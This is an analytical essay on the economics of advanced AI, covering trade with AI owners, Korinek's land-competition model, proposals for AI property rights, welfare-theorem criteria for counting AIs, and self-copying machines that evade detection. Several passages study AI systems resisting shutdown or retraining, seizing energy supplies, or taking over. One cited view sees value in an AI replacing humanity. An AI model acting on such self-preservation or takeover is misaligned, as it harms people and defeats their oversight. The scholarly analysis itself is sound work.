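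For example, suppose an AI that wants food arrives with 125 units of energy. As when the small economy opened to foreign trade, the price of food rises from 2 to 3, and people, who own the firm, can buy 108.3 units of food instead of 100. The AI buys the other 41.7 of the 150 units the firm now makes.

A model with a single representative household cannot show who loses, so we need two people, one who owns people's energy and one who owns the firm. Before the AI arrives, each eats 50 units. Afterwards, the energy owner gets 33.3 units and the firm's owner gets 75. The energy owner loses because the AI also sells energy, and workers would lose for the same reason if AI systems sold labour.

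The firm's owner could make up the energy owner's loss. The energy owner needs 150 to buy 50 units of food and has only 100. A transfer of 50 from the firm's profit of 225 would leave the firm's owner with 175, enough for 58.3 units. More generally, step 3 shows that people's combined income is enough to buy everybody's old bundle if we calculate prices with the transfers in place, though nothing in the market requires the winners to make those transfers.

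The proof also assumes that AI systems affect people only through prices, which excludes fraud, pollution and theft. It compares an economy with independent AI traders to one without them. If people had owned the AI's 125 units of energy too, they would have eaten all 150 units of food. A comparison with that case may be more relevant to someone deciding whether an AI should own itself.

### Korinek's model of competition for land

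In the small economy, the number of people and machines is fixed. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, lets both populations grow or shrink with the resources they absorb. If L_i is the population of type i (humans or machines) and x_i is what each member absorbs, the population in the next period is

L_i′ = G_i(x_i) L_i,

where G_i is a growth function. At the subsistence level s_i, the population stays constant. In Korinek's main example, output is

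Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α),

where T is a fixed resource such as land and A_h and A_m are the productivities of humans and machines. In a steady state, s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y. The possible steady-state combinations of humans and machines form what Korinek calls the absorption frontier.

Suppose that Y = 10√(L_h + 4L_m), so that a machine does the work of four people, and that each person and each machine needs one unit of output a year. If humans and machines each earn a competitive wage and receive rent on the land they own, we can work out the steady state for different divisions of the land.

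| Who owns the land | Humans | Machines | Yearly output | Wage of a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (no machines exist) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Humans | 133.3 | 66.7 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Half each | 92.6 | 218.1 | 310.6 | 0.16 |
| Machines | 0 | 400 | 400 | – |

When humans own all the land, machines allow more humans to live, although wages fall by half. Each machine earns just enough to maintain itself. Korinek notes that we can read this case as one where humans own the machines or one where the machines are "emancipated but broke". Legal freedom for machines therefore does not hurt humans in this model as long as humans keep the land. When machines own half the land, there are fewer humans than if machines had never existed, even though output has tripled. When machines own everything, they work only for one another, and the economy functions without human customers.

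A patient AI could get the land without cheating anyone, by buying it at full price from people who would rather spend the money now. The sellers would get what they wanted, but their descendants would have to live on wages too low to support them.

Korinek also shows that as machines become ever more productive, human wages and population fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds: humans keep all the income from the fixed resources, AI systems have no use for the fixed resources that go into human goods, or human labour remains essential for something AI systems need.

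This result depends on Thomas Malthus's assumption that populations grow until their members have only enough to subsist. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, treats this as one of several possible assumptions about humans and considers it most relevant to poor countries. If human numbers did not respond to income, machines that acquired land would make people poorer before reducing their numbers. Korinek also cites Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers with farm horses, which tractors replaced, though many people, unlike horses, own land.

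Korinek regards large technology companies as forerunners of AI agents. They absorb many resources to maintain and improve themselves, they accumulate wealth, and their shareholders have limited control over them. The Darden School of Business gives the example of server farms, on which such companies spent $20 billion in 2018. Korinek divided US spending in the second quarter of 2018 between humans and machines. At an annual rate, humans absorbed $13.9 trillion in consumption and machines $3.6 trillion in investment, while the two shared $3.5 trillion of government spending. Korinek thinks these figures greatly understate what AI absorbs, because companies record most of it as a business expense.

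These figures measure what machines use, not what they own. A server farm that will later pay dividends to people is an investment on their behalf, however much electricity it uses. A company that keeps its profits and uses them to grow indefinitely is more like an AI agent.

### The case for giving AI systems property rights

Trade benefits people only if AI systems respect their property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask why an AI as capable as a human, with goals that conflict with people's, would do so. Today such a system would be its developer's property, and the developer would want to switch it off or retrain it, so the AI would have a reason to resist. They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does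 better by attacking, whatever the other does.

Salib and Goldstein propose to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be useless, because after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce an ordinary trade, such as a vaccine for computing time. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking, so peaceful trade becomes an equilibrium.

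The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument depends heavily on how much each side cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange counts for only a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If exchanges happen daily, trade is worth more than attack to anyone who discounts the future by less than about 20% a year, but if they happen yearly, hardly anyone would be patient enough. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack does better to attack too.

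Trade must also remain worthwhile once AI systems surpass people at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because people do not need chips to live. But if it is short of energy, people lose this advantage, because they use energy too. Salib and Goldstein expect that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

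In the small economy, people do well when an AI has a use for their energy, because they own it and the AI has to buy it. But scarcity raises the energy's value to its owners and also makes it more tempting to steal. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose giving AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves without oversight, since a sudden gain in power could make theft more attractive than trade. They accept that their argument fails for an AI powerful enough to attack without loss or risk.

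Guive Assadi defends similar rights, including the right to earn wages and own stocks and land. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi contrasts this proposal with that of Salib and Goldstein, who imagine AI systems that still want to employ people. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* considers an AI that wants only paperclips. It could work, invest its earnings and buy paperclips. If there were many AI systems and none could take over alone, this might get it more paperclips than a risky rebellion would. The argument would be weaker if the AI systems could agree to divide people's property among themselves.

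Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes a different argument, based on economic growth. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent things, and their owners may keep them from the most valuable jobs. For example, the abolition of serfdom in Russia raised the country's total output by nearly 18%. The article predicts that AI systems with goals of their own will respond to the same incentives. It concedes that rights would transfer resources from people to AI systems, but argues that faster growth would eventually outweigh the loss, even if AI systems consumed half of everything.

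If the economy grew by 5% a year with AI rights and 3% without them, people's half of it would take 36 years to overtake what they would otherwise have had. If rights raised growth only from 3% to 3.5%, it would take 143 years. If the AI systems' share kept rising, people might never catch up.

In the small economy, people had 108.3 units of food when the AI was independent and brought 125 units of energy. They would have more food if they owned the AI and it supplied more than 17.4 units of energy, or 14% of what it brought when independent. On economic grounds alone, freeing it therefore makes sense only if it would be very unproductive while owned or if freeing it would greatly increase growth. The historical evidence also comes from human workers, who already had wants of their own. Developers may be able to train an AI to work well without pay, though Windfall Trust argues that misaligned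 systems would resist.

### Can people keep what they own?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy even if no AI attacked them. At present the economy serves people largely because it depends on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI systems do the work, most people lose their main source of income, and firms have less reason to produce what those people want.

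In the milder version of this scenario, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the small economy, when the AI arrives with 125 units of energy, people's food rises by 8.3% while their share of all food falls from 100% to 72%. By the standard of the gains-from-trade proof, they are better off. Kulveit and colleagues would still call such a decline, if it went far enough, an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards their own ends. The disagreement is about values, since a ranking of bundles covers what people consume but not how much of the world they control.

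In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. This can happen in a competitive market, but only to people who do not own enough of what the AI systems are buying. Landowners would get richer as AI systems bid up the price of land, while people with only their labour to sell could starve. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership or redistribution might support people for a time.

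They doubt that such arrangements would last. States have protected their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that could tax AI profits and rely on AI labour would need them much less, and the owners of AI companies could use their wealth to change the law. The gains-from-trade proof does not address this concern because it assumes that people keep their property.

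Salib and Goldstein give one reason for optimism, although they offer it in defence of AI rights. Foreign companies and non-citizens often cannot vote, yet governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, since that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. People in an economy run by AI systems might be protected in the same way, as long as they had something to offer. But this would protect workers better than landowners, because workers can stop working if they expect to lose everything, whereas land yields as much after a government confiscates it as before.

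## Whether AI owners count in the efficiency claim

Property and prices determine what each party ends up with. Whether the result is efficient also depends on whose gains and losses we compare. When an AI that wants energy owns the whole firm in the small economy, the outcome is efficient if we count the AI but not if we count only people. The first welfare theorem does not determine whether the AI belongs on the list of consumers.

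Perrier's version of the theorem for economies with advanced AI makes this list an explicit part of the model.

### Four statuses and seven conditions

Each non-human entity in the model has one of four statuses:

- A *tool* does what its technology and its assigned use determine. It has no welfare.
- A *delegate* chooses on behalf of a principal, such as a person who has asked it to do the shopping. Its objective may differ from the principal's welfare, and it does not count itself.
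- An *agent* counts because it acts in the economy as a self-directed decision-maker, even if people dispute whether that is a good enough reason.
- A *welfare subject* counts because it is the kind of being that morality protects, for example because it is conscious. It need not make any economic decisions.

The beings that count are therefore all humans, all agents and all welfare subjects. Perrier writes this set as B(σ), where σ is the assignment of statuses.

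The welfare of a counted being, W_i(x_i, r_i, s), depends on its goods x_i, its rights r_i and the state of public institutions s. Perrier includes rights because people value being free to choose, and because a choice made under manipulation is poor evidence of what is good for the chooser. An outcome is efficient if no feasible change in goods and tradable rights, with institutions held fixed, makes one counted being better off without making another worse off.

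By the restated theorem, a competitive equilibrium is efficient in this sense under seven conditions:

1. Every entity has its status before trade begins, or a set procedure determines it by then.
2. Every right that affects a counted being's welfare has a price, belongs to somebody by assignment or has institutional protection.
3. Each delegate wants exactly what its principal wants, or else faces a charge that leads it to choose what the principal would have chosen.
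4. Nobody can manipulate a counted being's beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or coming under rules that govern such conduct.
5. Buyers can verify where a product comes from, how good it is, who is liable for it and whether any AI involved behaves as promised, and prices reflect all this.
6. Everyone takes prices as given, each counted being buys the best bundle it can afford, and each tool uses the same goods in every feasible alternative.
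7. Each counted being has continuous preferences that are locally nonsatiated over the things that have prices.

The proof follows the classical one, except that it must also handle the AI systems that do not count. Tools' bundles never change, so they cancel out. Delegates have no bundles of their own, because their spending is part of their principals' bundles. If every AI is a tool, rights never vary, and buyers can verify everything, then the result is the classical theorem.

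Several of the conditions extend old ones. Perrier accepts that delegation, manipulation and verification are familiar market failures, but argues that AI makes them more common and more severe. For example, if AI systems can forge certificates of authenticity cheaply, genuine and fake goods sell at the same price. In a later paper on the second welfare theorem, Perrier points out that manipulation changes the ranking we use to judge the outcome, whereas an ordinary externality such as pollution makes people worse off by their own ranking.

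Profit shares do not appear in the restated theorem. Each being's budget is the cost of the goods it ends up with, so the source of its income makes no difference. An AI's dividends matter only through the goods it buys with them, and the AI's status determines how the proof treats those goods.

### The same outcome under different statuses

The example of the energy-buying AI shows that an efficient outcome can become inefficient when we count fewer beings, and the same can happen when we count more. Suppose people own the firm and, as before, making food leaves husks that people cannot use. A law bars AI systems from owning anything, so the husks rot. People eat 100 units of food, which is the best they can do, so the outcome is efficient if only people count. If an AI that wants husks also counts, the outcome is inefficient, because giving it the husks would help it and harm nobody.

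None of the four statuses in Perrier's scheme fits an AI that owns shares and pursues its own goals but does not count. Yet Perrier allows for this combination in principle, since acting autonomously is not enough to make a powerful AI count. The table applies each status to the outcome in which people have 70.7 units of food and the AI has 50 units of energy.

| Status of the AI | Changes we may consider | Is the outcome efficient? |
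|---|---|---|
| Agent or welfare subject | Those that leave the AI no worse off | Yes |
| Tool | Those that leave the AI exactly 50 units of energy | Yes |
| Delegate of a person who wants food | Any, with the AI's spending charged to that person | No |
| No status: it does not count and may lose its energy | Any | No |

Calling the AI an "agent" describes how it behaves, but all agents count in the efficiency claim. Calling it a "tool" is wrong because no technology fixes its purchases at 50 units of energy. The AI chose that amount and would have bought less with a smaller dividend.

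If the AI were a delegate, it would need a principal. Argentina's bill would require an automated company to have a human representative, who could nominally be that principal. The 50 units of energy would then count as the representative's own purchase, and condition 3 would hold only if the representative wanted to spend the money on energy rather than on something else, such as food.

Perrier also lets economists treat an AI as part of production if the AI does not count in the efficiency claim. But the proof requires production to have the highest possible value at the equilibrium prices. A process that uses 50 units of energy and makes nothing violates this requirement, because shutting it down would raise the value of production by 50.

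We could add a fifth status, for an owner that chooses for itself, does not count in the efficiency claim and may lose what it has. The proof then fails, because an alternative that takes away the AI's energy can give people more food without costing more in total. Calling the AI a tool restores the proof only by holding its bundle fixed, which gives the weaker result that the allocation is efficient given that bundle.

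### AI systems that shop for people

The delegate status suits an AI that buys things for someone else. The AI might buy the wrong things, and Perrier derives a limit on how much the person can lose if it does.

Let W(z) be the person's welfare from bundle z and U(z) the score that the delegate gives it. The mismatch between them is D(z) = U(z) − W(z). Of the bundles the person can afford, z# is the best for the person and z† is the one the delegate picks. The delegate gives its own pick at least as high a score, so

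W(z†) + D(z†) ≥ W(z#) + D(z#),

and therefore

W(z#) − W(z†) ≤ D(z†) − D(z#) ≤ 2 max|D|.

The person's loss is at most twice the delegate's largest error.

For example, suppose a person can afford three bundles, worth 10, 9 and 4 to them, and the delegate scores these 8.5, 10 and 5. It picks the second, so the person loses 1. The errors are −1.5, 1 and 1, so the middle expression limits the loss to 2.5 and the last expression limits it to 3. An error that is the same for every bundle does no harm: if the delegate overrated all three by 100, it would still choose the best bundle, and the middle expression would limit the loss to zero.

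The bound requires a common scale for the person's welfare and the delegate's score. This is a much stronger assumption than the welfare theorem needs, since the theorem uses utility numbers only to rank outcomes. If one delegate hires another, the final mismatch is the sum of the errors added at each delegation, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Condition 3 addresses the mismatch with a charge that corrects the delegate's choices. But anyone who could calculate the right charge would already know what the person wants, and could give the AI that objective instead. For practical use, Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of the reward models used in training. Liability requires less knowledge than setting the charge, because a court only has to recognise a bad purchase after it is made.

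Perrier's bound also takes prices as given. Hadfield and Koh point out that if many people delegate their shopping to AI systems, the systems' mistakes can change prices too, until prices no longer reflect what people want.

Suppose the firm in the small economy makes two foods. It can turn z units of energy into 10√z units of bread or 10√z units of fruit, and it splits 100 units of energy between them. People own everything. Each person's welfare depends on their amount of bread multiplied by their amount of fruit, so they would choose to spend half their money on each food. If everyone's AI spends 64% on bread instead, the economy changes as follows.

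| | People choose | Biased AIs choose |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used for bread and for fruit | 50 and 50 | 64 and 36 |
| Bread and fruit produced | 70.7 and 70.7 | 80 and 60 |
| Price of bread and of fruit | 1.41 and 1.41 | 1.60 and 1.20 |

With biased AIs, a unit of bread costs as much as 1.33 units of fruit. But people who have 80 units of bread and 60 of fruit would give up only 0.75 units of fruit for one more unit of bread. Markets clear and the firm maximises profit, yet it makes too much bread because the price of bread is higher than its value to people.

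According to Hadfield and Koh, prices stay in line with what consumers want if each consumer has little effect on prices and the AIs' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The second condition fails if the AIs share a bias, such as a preference for a particular marketplace, and it can also fail if a third party manipulates them.

Prices can match people's wants without making people better off. Suppose half the AIs spend 64% on bread and the other half spend 36%. Total spending is then evenly divided, and both prices are 1.41, as they should be. But every person gets the wrong bundle, a loss equivalent to giving up 4% of both foods. When all the AIs shared the same bias, the loss was equivalent to only 2%, because the higher price of bread limited how much of it they bought.

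Where sellers have market power, distorted purchases might help consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which AI systems' imperfect choices lower prices, which can leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. AI shoppers could also bring real markets closer to the Arrow–Debreu model by checking prices and researching products more easily than people can.

### Positions on counting AIs

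Some writers would count an AI that buys for itself. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, sees value in satisfying an advanced AI's preferences for their own sake, even when he strongly disagrees with its values. On this view, the AI's 50 units of energy in the small economy benefit somebody, and taking them away would be a transfer.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett applies a similar view to human extinction. If AI systems killed everyone and then built their own civilisation, this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today. But Barnett calls it a "catastrophe of replacement", because intelligent life from Earth could still spread through space. Whether that makes the loss smaller depends largely on whether the AI systems' lives have value.

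Many of Barnett's critics think AI owners would have no welfare, because AI systems would not be conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a future without conscious beings as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett replies that these critics assume without justification that biological brains have some special quality that computers cannot reproduce.

The welfare theorem cannot settle whether AI owners count, because its conditions for being a consumer are so weak that even a pension fund can meet them. Hardly anyone thinks that the fund itself can benefit, so people who would count an AI because of its preferences need to explain how it differs from the fund. They could answer that the AI's goals are its own, whereas the fund's goals come from the people it serves. But the AI's goals came from its training, so they would also need to explain when goals become an AI's own. People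 who would count an AI only if it is conscious face a different problem, because its purchases do not show whether it is.

The choice of list can change practical priorities. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* tentatively concludes that work on giving AI systems human preferences may be roughly neutral if the aim is to maximize the total welfare of all beings. The same work is much more clearly beneficial if the aim is to preserve the human species or to help people who already exist.

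Others are unsure whether AIs count. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration. Perrier takes status as given in the model and does not claim that any current AI has welfare.

Pareto efficiency is poorly suited to this uncertainty because a being either counts or doesn't. In the later paper, Perrier gives each AI a weight between 0 and 1, but any weight above 0 includes the AI in the comparison, so an AI with a weight of 0.01 can block a change just as a person can.

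Accounting for the probability that an AI has welfare requires comparing its welfare with people's, which the theorem does not do. Suppose the AI in the small economy has a 10% chance of having welfare. If it keeps its energy, people are certain to lose 29.3 units of food. In expected terms, this is worthwhile only if 50 units of energy would matter at least as much to an AI that had welfare as 293 units of food matter to people. We cannot determine from market prices whether the energy would matter that much.

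### When people choose how many AIs to create

So far we have asked whether to count an AI that already exists. But people can also decide whether to create one. Ordinary Pareto comparisons then break down, because we cannot easily say whether an AI is better off in an outcome where it never exists.

Economists met this problem when they asked whether people have too many or too few children. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2006) proposed two definitions of efficiency. Under *A-efficiency*, we compare outcomes only for the people who are alive in both. Under *P-efficiency*, we compare outcomes for everyone who could be born, which requires a utility level for not being born.

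In one of their examples, a parent has 100 units of a good, and raising a child costs 24 units. The parent's utility is the sum of the square roots of what each family member consumes. With two children, each family member gets 17.3 units and the parent's utility is 12.5. With one child, each gets 38 units and the parent's utility is 12.3. The parent prefers two children, but both outcomes are A-efficient. Starting from one child, adding a second and sharing equally would harm the first. If the first child kept 38 units, only 14 would be left for the parent and the second child, and the parent's utility would fall to 11.5.

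Now suppose people in the small economy own the firm and are deciding whether to create an AI and give it all the shares. If they do, they will eat 70.7 units of food instead of 100. The AI exists in only one of the two outcomes, so under A-efficiency we compare only people. Creating the AI is therefore inefficient, even if the AI would count once it existed.

Under P-efficiency, the answer depends on the utility we assign to not existing. If the AI would be better off existing with its 50 units of energy, the outcomes with and without it are both efficient, because each is better for someone. If it would be better off never existing, creating it is worse for everyone. Deleting an AI that already exists, however, would harm it.

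The two definitions also differ on an AI that works for people and suffers. If its work gives people more food than they would otherwise have, creating it is an improvement in the A sense, however bad its life is. Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2019), in *Efficiency and endogenous fertility*, raise the same problem for human births. They also show that A-efficiency can completely favour the founder of a family. If a child born at a different time counts as a different person, and parents have enough possible birth times to choose from, the founder can replace any child who keeps resources with one who uses them as the founder wishes. Only the founder's favourite outcome is then A-efficient, and if the founder cares nothing for descendants, that outcome leaves them with nothing and the economy collapses.

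Developers can replace an AI more easily than parents can replace a child. If one design would keep half of its earnings, a developer could instead create another that handed over everything. The first design would not exist in the new outcome, so its loss would not count. Counting AI systems under A-efficiency therefore gives them little protection if outcomes are compared before any of the systems are created.

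As an alternative, Pérez-Nievas and colleagues let the utility assigned to an unborn child depend on how well its living siblings do. An extra child might then count as an improvement only if it is no worse off than the average sibling. For AI systems, this would avoid putting a value on not existing. But the first AI would have no siblings, and a developer that treated its early systems badly would set a low standard for later ones.

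Whether anyone creates a new being depends partly on who owns its income. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt argue in *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility* that people may have too few children because parents have no claim on their children's income. Similarly, if an AI owned everything it earned, its developer would pay to train it and receive nothing, so the developer might not build it even if its work would be worth more than its cost. *Efficiency with endogenous population growth. Do children have too many rights?* (Pérez-Nievas, 2023) uses a stricter test, in which new lives raise welfare only if the people living them are no worse off than others of their generation. By that test, creating an AI that has to give up all its income might not raise welfare if other AI systems keep theirs.

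Golosov and colleagues also prove a first welfare theorem for economies in which families choose how many children to have. It requires that no family can improve its plan for its members at market prices, and that families affect one another only through prices. Extra children may lower wages when land is scarce, but this is not inefficient because it works through prices. The same reasoning would apply to AI workers that lowered human wages. Pollution is different because it affects other families directly. A tax on polluting goods may lead each person to consume the right amount, but parents still ignore the pollution that an additional child will cause, so a tax on births is needed too. Creating AIs might require a similar charge if their creators did not bear the cost of the pollution the AIs caused.

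An efficient population need not be well off. Córdoba and Liu (2022), in *Malthusian stagnation is efficient*, study an economy with a fixed amount of land and parents who care about their children. In the long run, doubling the land doubles the population and leaves consumption per person unchanged. Consumption per person depends on what it takes to raise a child. In the simplest version of the model, if half of all output goes to land, halving the goods needed per child halves consumption per person and quadruples the population.

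AI systems may be very cheap to copy. Creators who cared about them as these parents care about their children would then make a great many and give each one very little. Those who cared only about their own consumption would make an AI whenever it brought them more than it cost, whatever its life was like.

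## Self-copying machines in an economy where households own the firms

People can own every firm in a competitive economy and still end up consuming nothing. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the firms and electricity, while the machines own nothing and do not count as consumers. The machines copy themselves, and their software determines how much of their output goes into copies. Unless buyers can observe a machine's software perfectly, the only equilibrium that survives small copying errors is one in which people consume nothing.

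### How the machines produce

The economy has machines, electricity and a consumption good. H machines using E units of electricity produce F(H, E) units of output, and each unit can become either a new machine or a unit of the consumption good. Returns to scale are constant, a machine lasts for one period, and the supply of electricity is fixed at 1. Replacing the machines takes H units of output, which leaves F(H, 1) − H for people.

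For example, let F(H, E) = 4HE/(H + E). With all the electricity in use, H machines produce 4H/(H + 1).

| Machines H | Output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The efficient number of machines is 1, where "1" could stand for a million actual machines. The function illustrates the arithmetic but does not meet all of the paper's technical conditions. In particular, the paper assumes that output per unit of electricity rises without limit as the electricity put into a machine approaches zero, but with this function it is at most 4 units.

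Each firm runs one machine and chooses how much electricity to give it. With e units of electricity, the machine produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. Its software is a single number, h. The first h units of output become copies of the machine, and the rest becomes the consumption good. Every copy carries the same software. People can unplug a machine but cannot change its software.

For the number of machines to stay constant, each must make exactly one copy. At the efficient point, a machine uses 1 unit of electricity and produces 2 units of output, one copy and one unit of the consumption good. If the consumption good costs 1, electricity also costs 1. The firm sells the copy for what it paid for its own machine, earns 1 from the consumption good and pays 1 for electricity. Its profit is zero, as it must be under constant returns, so people get no income from their shares and live on what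 they earn from selling their electricity.

### When buyers can see the software

Suppose a copying error produces a few machines that each make 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of the consumption good when they get a full unit of electricity. The number of these mutants grows by 10% a generation, while the other machines only replace themselves. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if any small group of mutants dies out or stays negligible.

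If buyers can read the software, each kind of machine has its own price. The first welfare theorem then holds, but it does not determine the prices of machines that nobody is making, and stability depends on those prices.

If every kind of machine costs 1, a mutant's owner sells 1.1 worth of copies and 0.9 worth of the consumption good. The total is 2, the same as for any other machine, so the owner breaks even and has no reason to switch the mutant off, and the mutants spread. If machines that make more than one copy cost nothing, the owner earns only 0.9 and pays 1 for electricity. Using less electricity doesn't help, because the machine makes its worthless copies first. The owner's best choice is to switch it off, so the mutants die out.

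An efficient and stable equilibrium therefore exists when software is visible, although not every efficient equilibrium is stable.

### When all machines look alike

If nobody can see the software, all machines trade at one price. Ely and Szentes find two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the outcome is efficient and the machine price can be anything, because every firm buys one machine and sells one copy.

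The example's other equilibrium has three machines. Each gets a third of a unit of electricity, produces one unit of output and turns it into a copy. The software would keep making copies up to the limit of what a machine can ever produce, so it never switches to the consumption good.

Electricity is free in this equilibrium. A firm that sells one copy for the price of its own machine has nothing left to pay for electricity, so it would make a loss if electricity had a positive price. Machines must be free too, or firms would use the free electricity to make extra machines for sale. People therefore earn nothing from their electricity or their firms. The market for the consumption good clears because people have no money to buy it and nobody makes any.

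Only the equilibrium with zero consumption is stable. In the efficient equilibrium, firms cannot distinguish mutants from other machines, so they give both the same electricity. Mutants that each make 1.1 copies would grow from one machine in a million to about 1% of all machines in 97 generations. In the zero-consumption equilibrium, a machine has only enough electricity for one unit of output, so no software can make more than one copy. An efficient machine that appeared there would make one copy and have nothing left over for people.

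Ely and Szentes do not trace the path from one equilibrium to the other. They note that free disposal, which lets people throw surplus machines away, leaves their analysis essentially the same. To see why in the example, suppose every machine in use makes h copies, where h is between 1 and 4, and people scrap the ones they don't need. Firms run fewer machines with more electricity each, and people's consumption is (2 − √h)².

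| Copies per machine | Share of copies scrapped | People's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.07 |

Since all machines look alike, people scrap them at random. This reduces every kind in the same proportion, so a mutant that makes slightly more copies than the rest still becomes a larger share of the machines, and consumption falls again.

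### Why a precise signal is not enough

In practice, buyers would know something about a machine's record, so Ely and Szentes let them see a reading equal to the number of copies its parent made plus a random error between −a and a. In the efficient equilibrium every machine makes one copy, so readings fall between 1 − a and 1 + a. Machines with readings in this range all have the same price, because buyers expect them all to be efficient. Buyers can identify an over-copying machine only if its reading is above 1 + a.

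Suppose the market is as harsh as possible and destroys all the copies that carry such a reading. A mutant that makes h copies then grows each generation by a factor of at least

h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. At h = 1 this factor is exactly 1. The effect of a slightly larger h is the derivative

G(1 + a − h) − h g(1 + a − h),

where g is the probability density of the error. As h approaches 1, the first term approaches 1, because the copies almost always pass. The second approaches g(a), which is zero if the density is continuous, since errors larger than a never happen. The derivative is therefore 1, and a mutant that makes a tiny number of extra copies always spreads.

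The advantage in copying is first-order in the size of the mutation, while the penalty is second-order. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 and larger errors are steadily less likely, so that its density is a triangle. A mutant that makes 1 + ε copies then has a probability of 50ε² of being exposed, for ε up to 0.1. Halving ε halves the gain but cuts the probability of exposure to a quarter.

| Copies per machine | Probability of exposure | Growth per generation |
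|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | −45% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | +0.1% |

The signal eliminates the mutant that makes 1.1 copies, but not the one that makes 1.01. With a more precise signal, mutations still succeed, but they are smaller. Ely and Szentes conclude that zero consumption is the only stable outcome, however precise the signal.

Their theorem gives no timescale for this. With errors of up to 0.1, the fastest-spreading mutant would need about 1,900 generations to grow from one machine in a million to 1% of the total. With errors of up to 0.01, it would need about 184,000. If a generation lasted a month, that would be about 155 years in the first case and 15,000 in the second. These figures assume the harshest penalty, and mutants would spread faster under a milder one.

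The result also depends on large errors being rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a mutant that made 1.01 copies would have a 5% chance of being exposed. Under the harshest penalty, it would lose more copies than it gained and die out. The paper excludes this case by assuming a continuous density.

### The missing market

Hadfield and Koh call the result a "stark failure of the first welfare theorem". People hold every share and spend all their income, so ownership is not the cause. The proof fails because it assumes that no other production plan would earn more at the equilibrium prices. In the bad equilibrium, a firm with an efficient machine could use one unit of free electricity to make one unit of the consumption good, for a profit of 1. Every firm would want such a machine, but none can buy one because buyers cannot tell efficient machines from the others.

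So the missing market is the one for efficient machines. This market exists when software is visible, and the bad equilibrium then disappears. An owner that reinvests all its profits can also leave people with nothing to eat, but that owner chooses to reinvest, whereas every owner in this economy would rather consume.

In the efficient equilibrium, an owner loses little or nothing from over-copying because of the shared price. When machines cost 1, a mutant's owner earns as much as anyone else. People together lose 0.1 units of consumption for each tenth of a machine that nobody needs.

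### Would better contracts or rising costs help?

The economist Tyler Cowen suggested three changes to an earlier draft of the model in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. One was to drop constant returns to scale, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. But the example already has rising costs, because the supply of electricity is fixed. Going from 1 machine to 3 raises output only from 2 to 3. Rising costs eventually stop the machines from multiplying, but not before the machines absorb all the output. Costs that rose more steeply would help people only if they prevented a machine from making slightly more than one copy of itself at the efficient point.

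Cowen also objected that people in the model can do little except destroy the mutants they detect. He argued that if machines are risk-neutral, some contract should give them the right incentives. The machines in the model follow a fixed program, so no reward would change what they do. But people could adopt a stricter rule for which machines to keep.

Suppose the error has the triangular distribution with a maximum of 0.1, and a public authority scraps every machine with a reading above 1.095. Machines that make about 1.005 copies then lose 0.5% of those copies, so they exactly replace themselves. Every other kind dies out, including machines that make only one copy, because the authority occasionally scraps their copies too. People consume about 0.995, almost the efficient amount.

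This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns competitive markets without such a rule. A competitive buyer has no reason to reject a machine with a reading of 1.097, because nearly all machines with that reading are good. The authority scraps them anyway to stop the few bad ones from spreading. It would need to know the distribution of errors fairly well and to keep the limit fixed even if readings drifted upwards.

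Cowen's remaining suggestion was to consider mutants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. The owners of those machines would then bear the loss and have a reason to find the mutants. In Ely and Szentes's model, no particular owner has a reason to prevent the loss that mutants cause.

### Breeding and natural selection

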